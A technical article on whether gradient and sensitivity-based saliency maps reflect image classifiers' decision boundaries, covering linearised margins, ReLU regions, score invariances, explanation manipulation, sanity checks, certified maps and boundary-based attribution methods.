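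They tested the maps by deleting pixels in order of importance while recording the classifier's output. A lower average output means the map found the important pixels sooner. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet, the total indices scored 0.121, Integrated Gradients 0.123, a simple saliency map 0.174 and deletion in random order 0.235. On the other three networks, Integrated Gradients did slightly better than the total indices. The Sobol method has the advantage of not needing access to the inside of the network, but it took over six seconds per image, compared with 0.03 for a saliency map.

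Like all total indices, these are unsigned, so a bright cell may contain evidence for or against the class. Fel and colleagues offer a version that takes its sign from occlusion. It did worse than the unsigned version in the deletion test on ImageNet, where most photographs show a single object, but it was often better at pointing to the right object in photographs that show several.

The method is still in use. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) includes it as one of four ways to explain why a detector classifies an image as fake. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) computes Sobol indices for single neurons to study how they respond to several image alterations at once.

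To reduce computation, *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) estimates indices from existing samples of inputs and outputs, without changing the inputs one at a time. It handles about 200,000 inputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier, but these are the imprecisely set parameters of analog hardware, not pixels. So far it covers only first-order indices, which would miss s₂ and s₃ in the example f = 2s₁ + s₂s₃.

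## When does a sensitivity map point to the decision boundary?

Total indices and input gradients measure how a score changes, and they are defined without reference to the decision boundary. They still describe the boundary exactly for a linear classifier. For a neural network, how accurately they describe it depends on how much the gradient changes between the image and the boundary.

### Linear classifiers

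Let f(x) be the score difference between two classes, and suppose it is linear:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

As in the two-pixel example, the weight vector w is normal to the boundary. The derivative with respect to pixel i is w_i, so the gradient equals w for every image.

The squared weights also give the total indices. If the pixels are independent and each is +1 or −1, the total index of pixel i is w_i². For other independent pixels, it is w_i² times the pixel's variance.

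The margin is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, as before, where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. This is because a change of a given length alters f most when it is parallel to w.

Wang and colleagues point out that for a linear classifier, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and the average gradient inside Integrated Gradients all point along the normal to the decision boundary. But Integrated Gradients then multiplies that average by the change in each pixel, which turns it away from the normal. In the two-pixel example, with the image (0.9, 0.2) and a black baseline, the contributions to the score difference are 2.7 and −0.8, while the normal is (3, −4).

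### The linearised distance

The same formula works for a network whose scores are all linear near the image, with gradients in place of the weights. Class j overtakes the predicted class c when the change in S_j − S_c exceeds the lead S_c(x) − S_j(x), and the most efficient change is again parallel to the gradient of the difference. The smallest distance over all rival classes is

ρ̃(x) = min over j ≠ c of [S_c(x) − S_j(x)] / ‖∇S_c(x) − ∇S_j(x)‖

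The nearest rival class by linearised distance need not be the one with the second-highest score. If we add a third class to the two-pixel example, with S_C(x) = −x₁ − 4x₂ + 5, the scores at the image (0.9, 0.2) are 5.3 for A, 3.8 for B and 3.3 for C. A's lead over C is larger than its lead over B, at 2.0 compared with 1.5, but it also shrinks faster because its gradient has length 10 instead of 5. Dividing each lead by the length of its gradient gives a linearised distance of 0.2 to C and 0.3 to B. Finding the nearest rival therefore requires a gradient for every class, which means a thousand gradients per image on ImageNet.

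Etmann and colleagues prove that the formula gives the true margin if every score is a linear function plus a constant in a ball around the image that reaches at least as far as the boundary. They add that real networks typically violate this condition, but the formula can still be approximately right.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives a formula for the distance to a single rival class by approximating the boundary with a flat plane that touches it. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) applies this formula to quantisation, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory. The rounding changes the scores slightly. The boundary moves furthest where the gradient of the score difference is small, because the image has to change more there to offset the same change in score.

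For a network that is not linear, one can write down exactly what the formula leaves out, as *Neural Expansion* (2026) does for the distance to the boundary along any chosen direction. Along the direction that lowers the score difference f fastest, it is

distance = [f(x) + R] / ‖∇f(x)‖

Here R is the remainder, the amount by which f at the boundary point differs from its linear prediction. Setting R to zero gives the linearised distance, which is accurate if R is small compared with f(x). But R depends on the whole path to the boundary, so it cannot be found from any derivative taken at the image.

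### How well does it work on real networks?

Etmann and colleagues compared the linearised distance with the results of adversarial attacks, which search for a small change that alters the class. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several settings, varying how strongly they penalised the gradient of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce). For each network, they attacked 1,000 images it had not been trained on. They show image-by-image results for one network from each dataset, using an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest possible change. They call the correlation high in both cases and the linearised distance an adequate approximation, but give no correlation coefficient.

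This is good evidence about distance, but an attack can only give an upper limit on the margin, since a better attack might find a closer point. The networks had also been trained to have small gradients, which may have made them more linear than usual.

It is weaker evidence about direction, which a sensitivity map depends on. One of the attacks moved the image along the gradient of the loss until the class changed. On ImageNet, the more elaborate attacks consistently found smaller changes, so the gradient at the image did not generally point to the nearest part of the boundary.

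Other results on distance are mixed. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) followed the output of ReLU networks along the gradient from 200 test points. The linear prediction of where the output would reach zero was typically accurate even for a network with 938 parameters, and it improved with size, up to 6.4 million parameters. But the networks had only ten inputs, and the test used only points on which two classifiers disagreed. Such points tend to lie close to a boundary, and linear predictions are less error-prone over short distances. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) computes points on the boundary directly. It reports that boundaries can be highly nonlinear even locally, and that explanations based on a linear approximation can therefore be unreliable.

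### Linear regions

In a ReLU network, we can see exactly how the gradient can mislead. The scores stay linear as long as no ReLU unit switches between on (positive input) and off (zero output). The images that share one pattern of on and off units form a linear region, which has flat sides. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows how to find the region around an image, and the linear function inside it, with little more computation than running the network once. The method also works for networks with max pooling or leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

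The boundary between two classes can bend only where regions meet. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with tiny networks that learn XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), which no linear classifier can learn.

The gradient at an image is perpendicular to the line where the linear function of its own region is zero, but that line may lie outside the region, where the function no longer applies. A small network with two pixels and two ReLUs shows what happens:

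f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x₁ − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 0.6)

The classifier predicts A when f is positive. At the image (0.5, 0.5) the first unit is on and the second is off, so in this region f = x₁ − 0.3. Its value is 0.2 and its gradient is (1, 0). According to the linear formula, the boundary is 0.2 away, at (0.3, 0.5). But the first unit switches off when x₁ falls to 0.4, and darkening pixel 1 further leaves f at 0.1. The line x₁ = 0.3 is not part of the decision boundary anywhere.

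The nearest real boundary point is (0.42, 0.66), where both units are on. It is 0.179 away, and the normal there is (1, −2). The linearised distance is only 12% too large, but the gradient is 63° away from the normal. The map shows no sensitivity to pixel 2, although pixel 2 accounts for 80% of the normal's squared length. Therefore, a good estimate of the distance, such as the one Etmann and colleagues found, doesn't guarantee a good map.

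Moving the image to the predicted point and checking its class would have revealed this error. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) uses this check in an algorithm for determining whether an image's class can change within a given distance. If the predicted point still has the original class, it must lie outside the region being examined. But another part of the same boundary piece may lie inside the region and within the given distance, so the algorithm can't ignore the piece. It continues through neighbouring regions until it finds a class change, rules one out, or stops without an answer.

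Wang and colleagues argue that misleading gradients are common in practice. Attacks that recompute the gradient after each small step typically beat an attack that takes one large step, which would be surprising if the first gradient pointed the right way. They also note that finding the exact nearest boundary piece of a piecewise linear network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

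In theory, a classifier can be designed so that its gradient gives the direction of the nearest boundary point. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) considers a two-class classifier whose output is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The gradient of such a function has length 1 and gives the direction of the boundary, even if the boundary is curved. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) proves something similar for networks whose output can never change by more than the distance the image moves. If f(x) is 0.3, the boundary must be at least 0.3 away. For an optimal network of this kind trained with a particular loss, the point x − f(x)∇f(x) lies on the boundary, so it is the nearest boundary point to x. The proof assumes two classes with a gap between them and a perfectly optimised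 network. A trained network only approximates this, although in a test with two snowflake-shaped classes the predicted points fell on the boundary.

### Two theorems about smoothness

Ordinary networks come with no such guarantee, but the gradient should still be close to the normal if it changes little on the way to the boundary. Proposition 1 of Wang and colleagues makes this precise. Suppose that, within some distance of the image x, moving the image by any amount changes the gradient by at most λ times that amount. Let x′ be the nearest boundary point, assume that it lies within that distance, and let n be the normal there. Then

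‖n − ∇S_c(x)‖ ≤ λ ‖x − x′‖

Wang and colleagues prove this in one step. They take n to be the gradient at x′, and the assumption already limits how far the gradients at x and x′ can differ. The proposition therefore shows that two quantities matter (the distance to the boundary and how fast the gradient changes on the way there), but not that gradients are close to normals in any particular network.

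In a ReLU network the gradient jumps at every border between regions, so λ can be very large. In the example with two ReLUs, the gradient changes by 2 at a border only 0.1 away, so λ is at least 20. The proposition then allows a gap of 3.6, more than the length of the normal.

Taking n to be the gradient of a single score also fails when each class has its own score. It works for a two-class classifier with one output, because that output is the score difference and its gradient at x′ is the normal. In the linear two-pixel example, the gradient of A's score is (5, 4) at both the image and the boundary, so the gap is zero, but the true normal is almost perpendicular to that gradient. Replacing S_c with the score difference fixes the proposition.

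Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues concerns randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and combines the classifier's outputs. The gradient of the smoothed score is the SmoothGrad map of the original score. The theorem covers a one-layer network, ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d), and assumes that the smoothed gradient does not become too short between the image and the boundary. Under these conditions, the smoothed gradients at the image and at the boundary differ by an amount at most roughly proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise should therefore bring the two gradients closer together.

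The theorem is much narrower than this suggests. The gradient of such a one-layer network is always a multiple of the same weights w, with or without noise, so its length can change but not its direction. The proof also replaces the distance to the boundary with a radius within which smoothing guarantees that the predicted class stays the same. That radius is a lower bound on the distance, so the replacement is valid in an upper bound only when the two are equal.

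Wang and colleagues also tested the idea on a ResNet-50, using 500 images and 50 noisy copies of each. The difference between the SmoothGrad map at an image and the one near the boundary fell as the noise increased. This is the more useful evidence because the network has many layers. However, averaging gradients that point in different directions also shortens the average, which reduces the difference even if the two maps are no better aligned. The boundary is also that of the smoothed classifier, which can be in a different place from the original classifier's.

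### Measuring the gap

To test their account of adversarial training, Wang and colleagues measured the gap in Proposition 1 for ResNet-50 networks, using 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image they ran several attacks, kept the closest point at which the class changed, and computed the gradient of the original class's score there. The gap is the length of the difference between this gradient and the gradient at the image. In the table, a "total" bound limits the length of the whole change that adversarial training makes to an image, and a "per pixel" bound limits the change to each pixel.

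| Dataset and training | Gap | Average distance to the boundary point | Images where the search succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, standard | 8.48 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, total bound 3.0 | 0.41 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, per pixel 4/255 | 2.25 | 2.058 | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, per pixel 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.949 | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 59.9 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, total bound 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.096 | 99.9% |

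On ImageNet the gap fell from 8.48 for the standard network to 0.41 for the adversarially trained one, a factor of about 21. This happened even though the boundary was almost five times as far away, and a longer path should give the gradient more opportunity to change. Dividing the gap by the distance gives about 15 and 0.16 respectively, but the comparison is rough because it divides one aggregate by another. The search also failed for more than a quarter of the images in the first two rows, and in those cases the procedure returns the last point of the first attack, which isn't on the boundary. Failed searches are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the per-pixel rows have almost none and still show much smaller gaps than the standard network.

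The length of the gradients is a bigger worry. Dividing all of a network's scores by 20 makes every gradient 20 times shorter and the gap 20 times smaller, but doesn't change the predictions, the boundary or the angles between gradients. Adversarial training is known to shorten gradients. Working out how much of the fall this explains would require the lengths of the gradients, the angles between them, or the gap as a fraction of the length. Wang and colleagues report none of these in the main text or the appendix. They refer readers to the appendix for a boxplot of the gaps, but the boxplots there show how well the maps locate objects.

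Other experiments suggest that the shortening could be large enough to matter. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the gradient of the loss on ImageNet. For a Swin Transformer (an image classifier built from attention layers), its average length was 28.7 after standard training and 0.31 after adversarial training, a factor of about 93. For ResNet-50, the sum of the absolute derivatives fell from 3,013 to 56.82, a factor of 53. Both factors are larger than 21, but they describe the gradient of the loss, which also becomes very short when a network is confident and correct, so they can't be used to correct the gap in the scores.

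Did the gradients also become more constant in direction? Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, offer a better quantity for this than λ. They divide the curvature of a function (how fast its gradient changes, in the direction where it changes fastest) by the length of the gradient. For short moves, the relative change in the gradient is then at most about

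‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≲ ‖x′ − x‖ × normalised curvature

Multiplying f by a constant has no effect on either side. A relative change of 0.5 or less also guarantees an angle of at most 30°. Both groups measured the normalised curvature of the loss:

| Network and training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swin, ImageNet, standard | 28.7 | about 10,000 |
| Swin, ImageNet, adversarial | 0.31 | 2.17 |
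| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, standard | 19.66 | 270.89 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, adversarial | 7.99 | 63.79 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, low-curvature | 22.04 | 69.50 |

Adversarial training reduced the normalised curvature by a factor of four on CIFAR-100 and by a factor of several thousand on ImageNet. The ImageNet averages are imprecise because the values for the standard network vary enormously between images. Still, gradients seem to have become steadier as well as shorter.

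The normalised curvature of the loss depends partly on the scale of the scores. For a linear classifier with two classes, it is the probability of the correct class times ‖w‖, so shrinking the weights reduces it even though the gradient of the score keeps the same direction. Srinivas and colleagues suspect a related effect in their results, where penalising the length of the gradient unexpectedly reduced the curvature too. This may account for some of the fall in the table, although a factor of several thousand would be a lot to explain this way.

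The values are also too high to guarantee alignment. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, an attack with a change of length 0.2 reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 77% to 45%, so for many images the boundary was at most 0.2 away. Multiplying 0.2 by 63.79 gives a limit of about 13 on the relative change, but a useful limit would have to be below 1. The real change may be much smaller than the limit. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient of the loss grew considerably along the path of an attack, even for their adversarially trained network, so measurements at the image alone are likely to be too optimistic.

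Adversarial training probably brings gradients closer to boundary normals, but the fall from 8.48 to 0.41 doesn't measure how much closer. The low-curvature networks in the last row of the table would make a good test. Srinivas and colleagues built them from smoother activation functions and limited how strongly each layer can amplify its input. Their gradients are about as long as the standard network's, but their curvature is about a quarter as large. If the gap shrank for these networks too, shorter gradients could not be the reason. A simpler improvement would be to report the angle between the score difference's gradient at the image and its gradient at the boundary.

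### A worked example

For the function from the previous section, one can calculate all of this by hand:

f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂x₃

Let f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃ be the score difference between two classes, so that the boundary is where f = 0, and let the pixels take any value for now. At the image (1, 1, 1), f is 3 and the gradient (2, x₃, x₂) is (2, 1, 1), with length √6. The linearised distance to the boundary is therefore 3/√6 ≈ 1.225, and the predicted boundary point is (0, 0.5, 0.5). But f is 0.25 there, so the class has not changed. The linear prediction falls short because it assumes a constant gradient, whereas reducing pixel 2 or pixel 3 also reduces the other's effect on the score.

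To find the true distance, one minimises the distance to (1, 1, 1) among the points where f = 0. At the nearest point pixels 2 and 3 are equal. Call their value t. Then x₁ must be −t²/2, and the squared distance is

(1 + t²/2)² + 2(1 − t)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives t³ + 6t − 4 = 0, so t is about 0.626. The nearest boundary point is (−0.196, 0.626, 0.626), at a distance of 1.308. A straight line along the original gradient also reaches the boundary, but at a distance of 1.348.

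The normal at the nearest point is (2, 0.626, 0.626), at an angle of 11° to the gradient at the image. By Wang and colleagues' measure, the gap is 0.53. Dividing f by 20 would reduce the gap to 0.026 but leave the angle unchanged.

To compare the pixels, one can square the derivatives and divide by their sum:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the squared gradient at the image | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
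| Share of the squared normal at the nearest boundary point | 0.836 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Share of class changes when one pixel flips between +1 and −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total indices were 4, 1 and 1, and the squared derivatives of this function have the same values at every image made of +1s and −1s. The first row therefore gives the shares for both measures, and both give pixels 2 and 3 about twice their share at the boundary.

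The last row is different again because it allows only the values +1 and −1. The term 2x₁ is then always larger in size than x₂x₃, so f has the same sign as pixel 1. Flipping pixel 2 or pixel 3 changes the score by 2 but never changes the class. These two pixels have a share in the normal only because the nearest boundary point has pixel values such as 0.626, which no image in this set can have.

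## Can the map change while the decisions stay the same?

The previous section compared a given classifier's gradient with its boundary. If we fix only the boundary, a great many different maps are compatible with it, because a classifier's decisions do not determine its scores.

### Adding the same function to every score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe the simplest case. Take any function g of the image and add it to the score of every class:

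S̃_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)

The differences between scores stay the same, so the predicted class does too, for every possible image. The softmax probabilities are also unchanged, since every exponential gains the same factor exp(g(x)), which cancels in the division. But the input gradient becomes

∇S̃_c(x) = ∇S_c(x) + ∇g(x)

In the two-pixel example, adding g = −5x₁ to every class's score changes A's score from 5x₁ + 4x₂ to 4x₂. The map of A's score now shows no sensitivity to pixel 1, although the classifier still classifies every image as before. We can even choose the map in advance, because setting g = q − S_A turns A's score into any function q we like.

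Total indices can change too. When each pixel is either +1 or −1, the total indices of A's score go from 25 and 16 to 0 and 16. The low mean dimensions that Hoyt and Owen found before softmax are therefore a property of the scores, and a network with identical probabilities could have much higher mean dimensions before softmax.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on a convolutional network by adding to every score a term that depends strongly on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. The paper then draws maps with Grad-CAM, which adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by the average gradient of the output with respect to it. The alteration badly distorted the maps made from scores but did not change those made from probabilities.

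The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't constrain g. Instead, g depends on the initial weights, the architecture and any penalty on the weights.

The gradient of a score difference escapes the problem because g cancels. So does the gradient of the log-probability:

∇ log p_c = Σ p_j (∇S_c − ∇S_j), summed over all classes j

This is a weighted sum of the gradients of the score differences. With more than two classes, it can point in a different direction from every one of those gradients. In the three-class example from the previous section, the gradient of A's log-probability at (0.9, 0.2) is (1.09, 0.14). Pixel 2 has very little weight in this gradient, even though it has the larger weight in both boundary normals, (3, −4) and (6, 8), because its two contributions have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

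*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar formula for Grad-CAM. Before Grad-CAM's last step removes negative values, the map of a probability is a weighted sum of differences between score maps. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) uses score differences directly. Its options include subtracting the mean or the maximum of the other classes' scores from the target class's score. The maximum version describes the boundary with the runner-up class, which may not be the nearest boundary.

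Like the gradient of the loss, the gradients of probabilities and log-probabilities nearly vanish when a network is confident, so noise can easily dominate them. The gradient of a score difference doesn't shrink just because the network is confident. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities but makes an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM.

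Although g can be anything, the maps of ordinary networks look somewhat like the objects in the photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the scores double as a rough model of what each class looks like. We can read exp(S_c(x)), suitably scaled, as the joint probability density of the image x and the class c. The input gradient is then the direction in which the image becomes more typical of the class.

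To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100 with a penalty that improved the implicit model of the images, and others with a penalty that made it worse. The maps were clearer with the first penalty and noisier with the second. But a network with a penalty only on the length of its gradients also had clear maps. A separate classifier recognised 80% of the images generated from that network, compared with 73% for the network trained to model images better and 59% for an ordinary one. So the clearer maps might come from smoother functions in general. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid maps of score gradients, or at least to use them only on networks trained with the image-modelling penalty or the gradient-length penalty.

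### Multiplying the score difference

There is a second freedom, which preserves the decisions but not the probabilities. Let F be the score difference between two classes, and multiply it by a function h that is positive everywhere. The product has the same sign as F for every image, so the boundary stays where it is. The new gradient is

∇(hF) = h∇F + F∇h

On the boundary F is zero, so the second term vanishes and the gradient keeps its direction. Elsewhere the second term can turn the gradient any way one likes. To obtain a chosen gradient v at an image x, one can use

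h(z) = exp(a · (z − x)), where a = (v − ∇F(x)) / F(x)

This h equals 1 at x itself, so even the score difference at that image doesn't change.

Suppose we want the two-pixel classifier to appear insensitive to pixel 1 at (0.9, 0.2), where F is 1.5 and its gradient is (3, −4). Choosing v = (0, −4) gives a = (−2, 0). The table compares the result with the original classifier and with the one with −5x₁ added to both scores. The last row keeps B's score and changes A's to produce the new difference.

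| | Gradient of A's score at the image | Gradient of the score difference at the image | Gradient of the score difference at the nearest boundary point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | (5, 4) | (3, −4) | (3, −4) |
| −5x₁ added to both scores | (0, 4) | (3, −4) | (3, −4) |
| Difference multiplied by h | (2, 4) | (0, −4) | (4.30, −5.73) |

All three classifiers make the same decisions on every image. In the last row, the gradient at the boundary is longer than before but has the same direction. The linearised distance at the image also rises from 0.3 to 0.375, although the true margin is still 0.3. With more than two classes, multiplying all the scores by the same h keeps them in the same order.

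Differences in h can arise in practice, since two networks can learn the same boundary but differ in how quickly their confidence grows away from it. Smoothness limits the effect near the boundary, where F is small and turning the gradient by a given amount therefore takes a steeper h.

Measures that use only the predicted class, such as the share of class changes when a pixel flips, are immune to both freedoms.

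The maps of two classifiers can differ even more if the classifiers only have to agree on realistic images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) treats such images as a curved surface within the space of all possible images. A classifier's outputs on the surface don't determine its derivatives perpendicular to it, so someone who wants to hide what the classifier uses can choose those derivatives freely. But the altered classifier may make different decisions on images off the surface.

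### Isn't a map of the score supposed to explain the score?

One reply is that a map of A's score should change when someone adds −5x₁ to that score. Integrated Gradients, for instance, is still complete for the altered score.

The reply is correct, so the map remains useful wherever the score itself matters. For example, if a program sorts photographs by their score for "dog", a map of that score shows which pixels affect a photograph's place in the list. Some classifiers apply every label whose score exceeds a threshold. Adding g to those scores would change the decisions, so the first freedom doesn't exist for these classifiers.

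Finding objects is another safe use of the map, because one can check the map against the photograph. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that both gradient methods and methods like Integrated Gradients locate the relevant region better when applied to scores than to probabilities.

The reply doesn't help someone who wants to know why a network chose A over B, or where its boundary is. It also doesn't justify comparing two networks by their score maps, because the maps can differ even when the decisions are the same. Using score differences removes g from the comparison, but removing h as well requires taking gradients on the boundary or using a measure that depends only on the predicted class.

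### Changing the image instead

An attacker who can't alter the network can still change the map by altering the image. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) searched for barely visible changes to a photograph that would turn its map into one they had chosen, while keeping the network's outputs almost the same. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. The attack worked on all six kinds of map they tried, including the input gradient and Integrated Gradients.

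They explain this geometrically. The gradient of an output is perpendicular to the surface of images that share the same output value. If the surface bends sharply, a small step along it can turn the gradient a lot. They prove that for a smooth network, the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature of the surface times the length of the path along it, provided the gradient doesn't become too short. In a ReLU network, these surfaces have kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

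Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the map from a copy of the network in which a smoother function replaces each ReLU. This made the maps much harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted the smoothed map. SmoothGrad helped about as much but needed more computation.

The smoothed copy may no longer behave like the original, though. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured how far an attack could turn the gradient of the log-probability, on a scale from 0 to about 2. Replacing the ReLUs after training reduced this measure from 0.61 to 0.00, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. A perfectly stable map of the altered network therefore does little to explain the original. A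 vision transformer lost less accuracy, dropping from 67% to 59%.

Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend training with a larger learning rate instead, which tends to produce functions with less curvature. For the ResNet-50, this reduced the measure to 0.10 and raised accuracy to 83%. They have not yet tried it on the full ImageNet dataset.

### Does the map change when the decisions do?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, approached the problem from the other side. They changed what a network had learned and checked whether its maps changed too. They used two tests:

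- **Randomising the model:** replace the learned weights with random ones, starting from the top layer and working down, and compare the maps before and after.
- **Randomising the data:** shuffle the training labels, train a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights, the maps from the input gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed the test. Guided Backprop, a version of the input gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed nearly the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no classifier.

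With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions changed almost at once. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values, so shapes from the photograph remain visible in the maps.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had already objected to an earlier version of this work. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline these pixels get zero attribution in any network. Two maps with that many shared zeros look highly correlated if one ignores the signs. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the maps of the trained and randomised networks fell to zero.

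The choice of task also matters. An MNIST image contains only the digit, so an untrained network may highlight the same pixels as a trained one, and both maps could be right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks without this problem in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed the sanity check on this task because it highlighted the correct object for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

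Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the randomisation test. The first is that random noise gets an excellent result because two noisy maps never resemble each other, which gives noisy gradients an advantage. The second is that randomising the upper layers may leave much of the network's behaviour intact. In a ResNet-34, the scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, since skip connections carry information around that layer. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image instead, Guided Backprop did better than the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, which reversed the ranking from randomisation.

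Researchers still use the tests, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes one as a complementary diagnostic, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting maps, recommends at least one, along with a measure of stability. Failing on a well-chosen task is a good reason to distrust a method, but passing shows much less. If a map consists mostly of the gradient of g, and g depends on the network's weights, randomising the weights will change the map. The method will then pass even though g has no effect on any decision.

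### Certified maps

Recent work tries to prove that maps are stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced the first guarantees for individual pixels. Their procedure works with any method of making maps:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to the image, compute the map, and label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
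2. Repeat this with fresh noise, 100 times in their main experiments.
3. Certify a pixel if, with high confidence, it gets the same label with a probability above a threshold τ. Otherwise abstain.

The label of a certified pixel, meaning the one it gets most often under noise, then stays the same for any change to the image shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this length spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would alter each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level.

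Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. In pixel-level maps, they could certify hardly any pixels for most gradient methods, including the input gradient, Guided Backprop, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the network's output, had the highest certification rate. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network by fixed rules, came second.

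A certified map can still be uninformative. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would have every pixel certified. When Anani and colleagues computed the gradient at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18, many more pixels were certified, but only because the map was almost the same grid for every image. It located objects no better than chance.

Two papers from 2026 extend the idea, though neither offers much evidence on pixel maps yet. *EnsembleSHAP* guarantees that an attribution will reveal some of the features an attacker has changed, but tests this mainly on text. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* argues for certifying a prediction and its explanation together, and proposes smoothing the explanation to limit how fast it can change.

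*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) certifies a stability rate, which is closer to a decision. The method keeps only the parts of the image that a map marks as important, blanks out the rest, and records the predicted class. It then restores up to r of the missing parts at random and checks whether the class changes. The stability rate is the proportion of these additions that leave the class the same. In one photograph of a loggerhead turtle, restoring three parts changed the prediction to "coral reef". Estimating the rate to within 0.1 with 90% confidence takes only 150 samples, however large the network is. The rate depends only on predicted classes, so neither g nor h can affect it for a given selection of image parts.

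## Can a map be computed from the boundary itself?

Adding the same function to every class score, or rescaling the difference between two class scores, can change the gradient at an image, but neither changes the direction of the difference's gradient on the boundary. This is a good reason to compute the map at a boundary point near the image. Wang and colleagues proposed two methods that use such a point. The Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) is the gradient at that point. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is Integrated Gradients with that point as the baseline, which removes the need to choose between a black image and a white one.

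### Searching for the nearest class change

For an image x with predicted class c, the procedure is:

1. Run projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image in small steps while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. Try several distances. For the standard ImageNet network these ranged from 0.14 to 1.1.
2. Run two more attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and an automatically tuned version of PGD.
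3. Keep the closest point x′ at which the class has changed. If every attack failed, keep the last point that PGD reached.
4. Compute one of the two maps:

BSM_i(x) = ∂S_c(x′) / ∂x′_i

BIG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In practice, BIG approximates the integral with 20 points between x′ and x.

An exact search would be better, but it is NP-hard. A network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off units, and any of the corresponding regions may contain a piece of the boundary.

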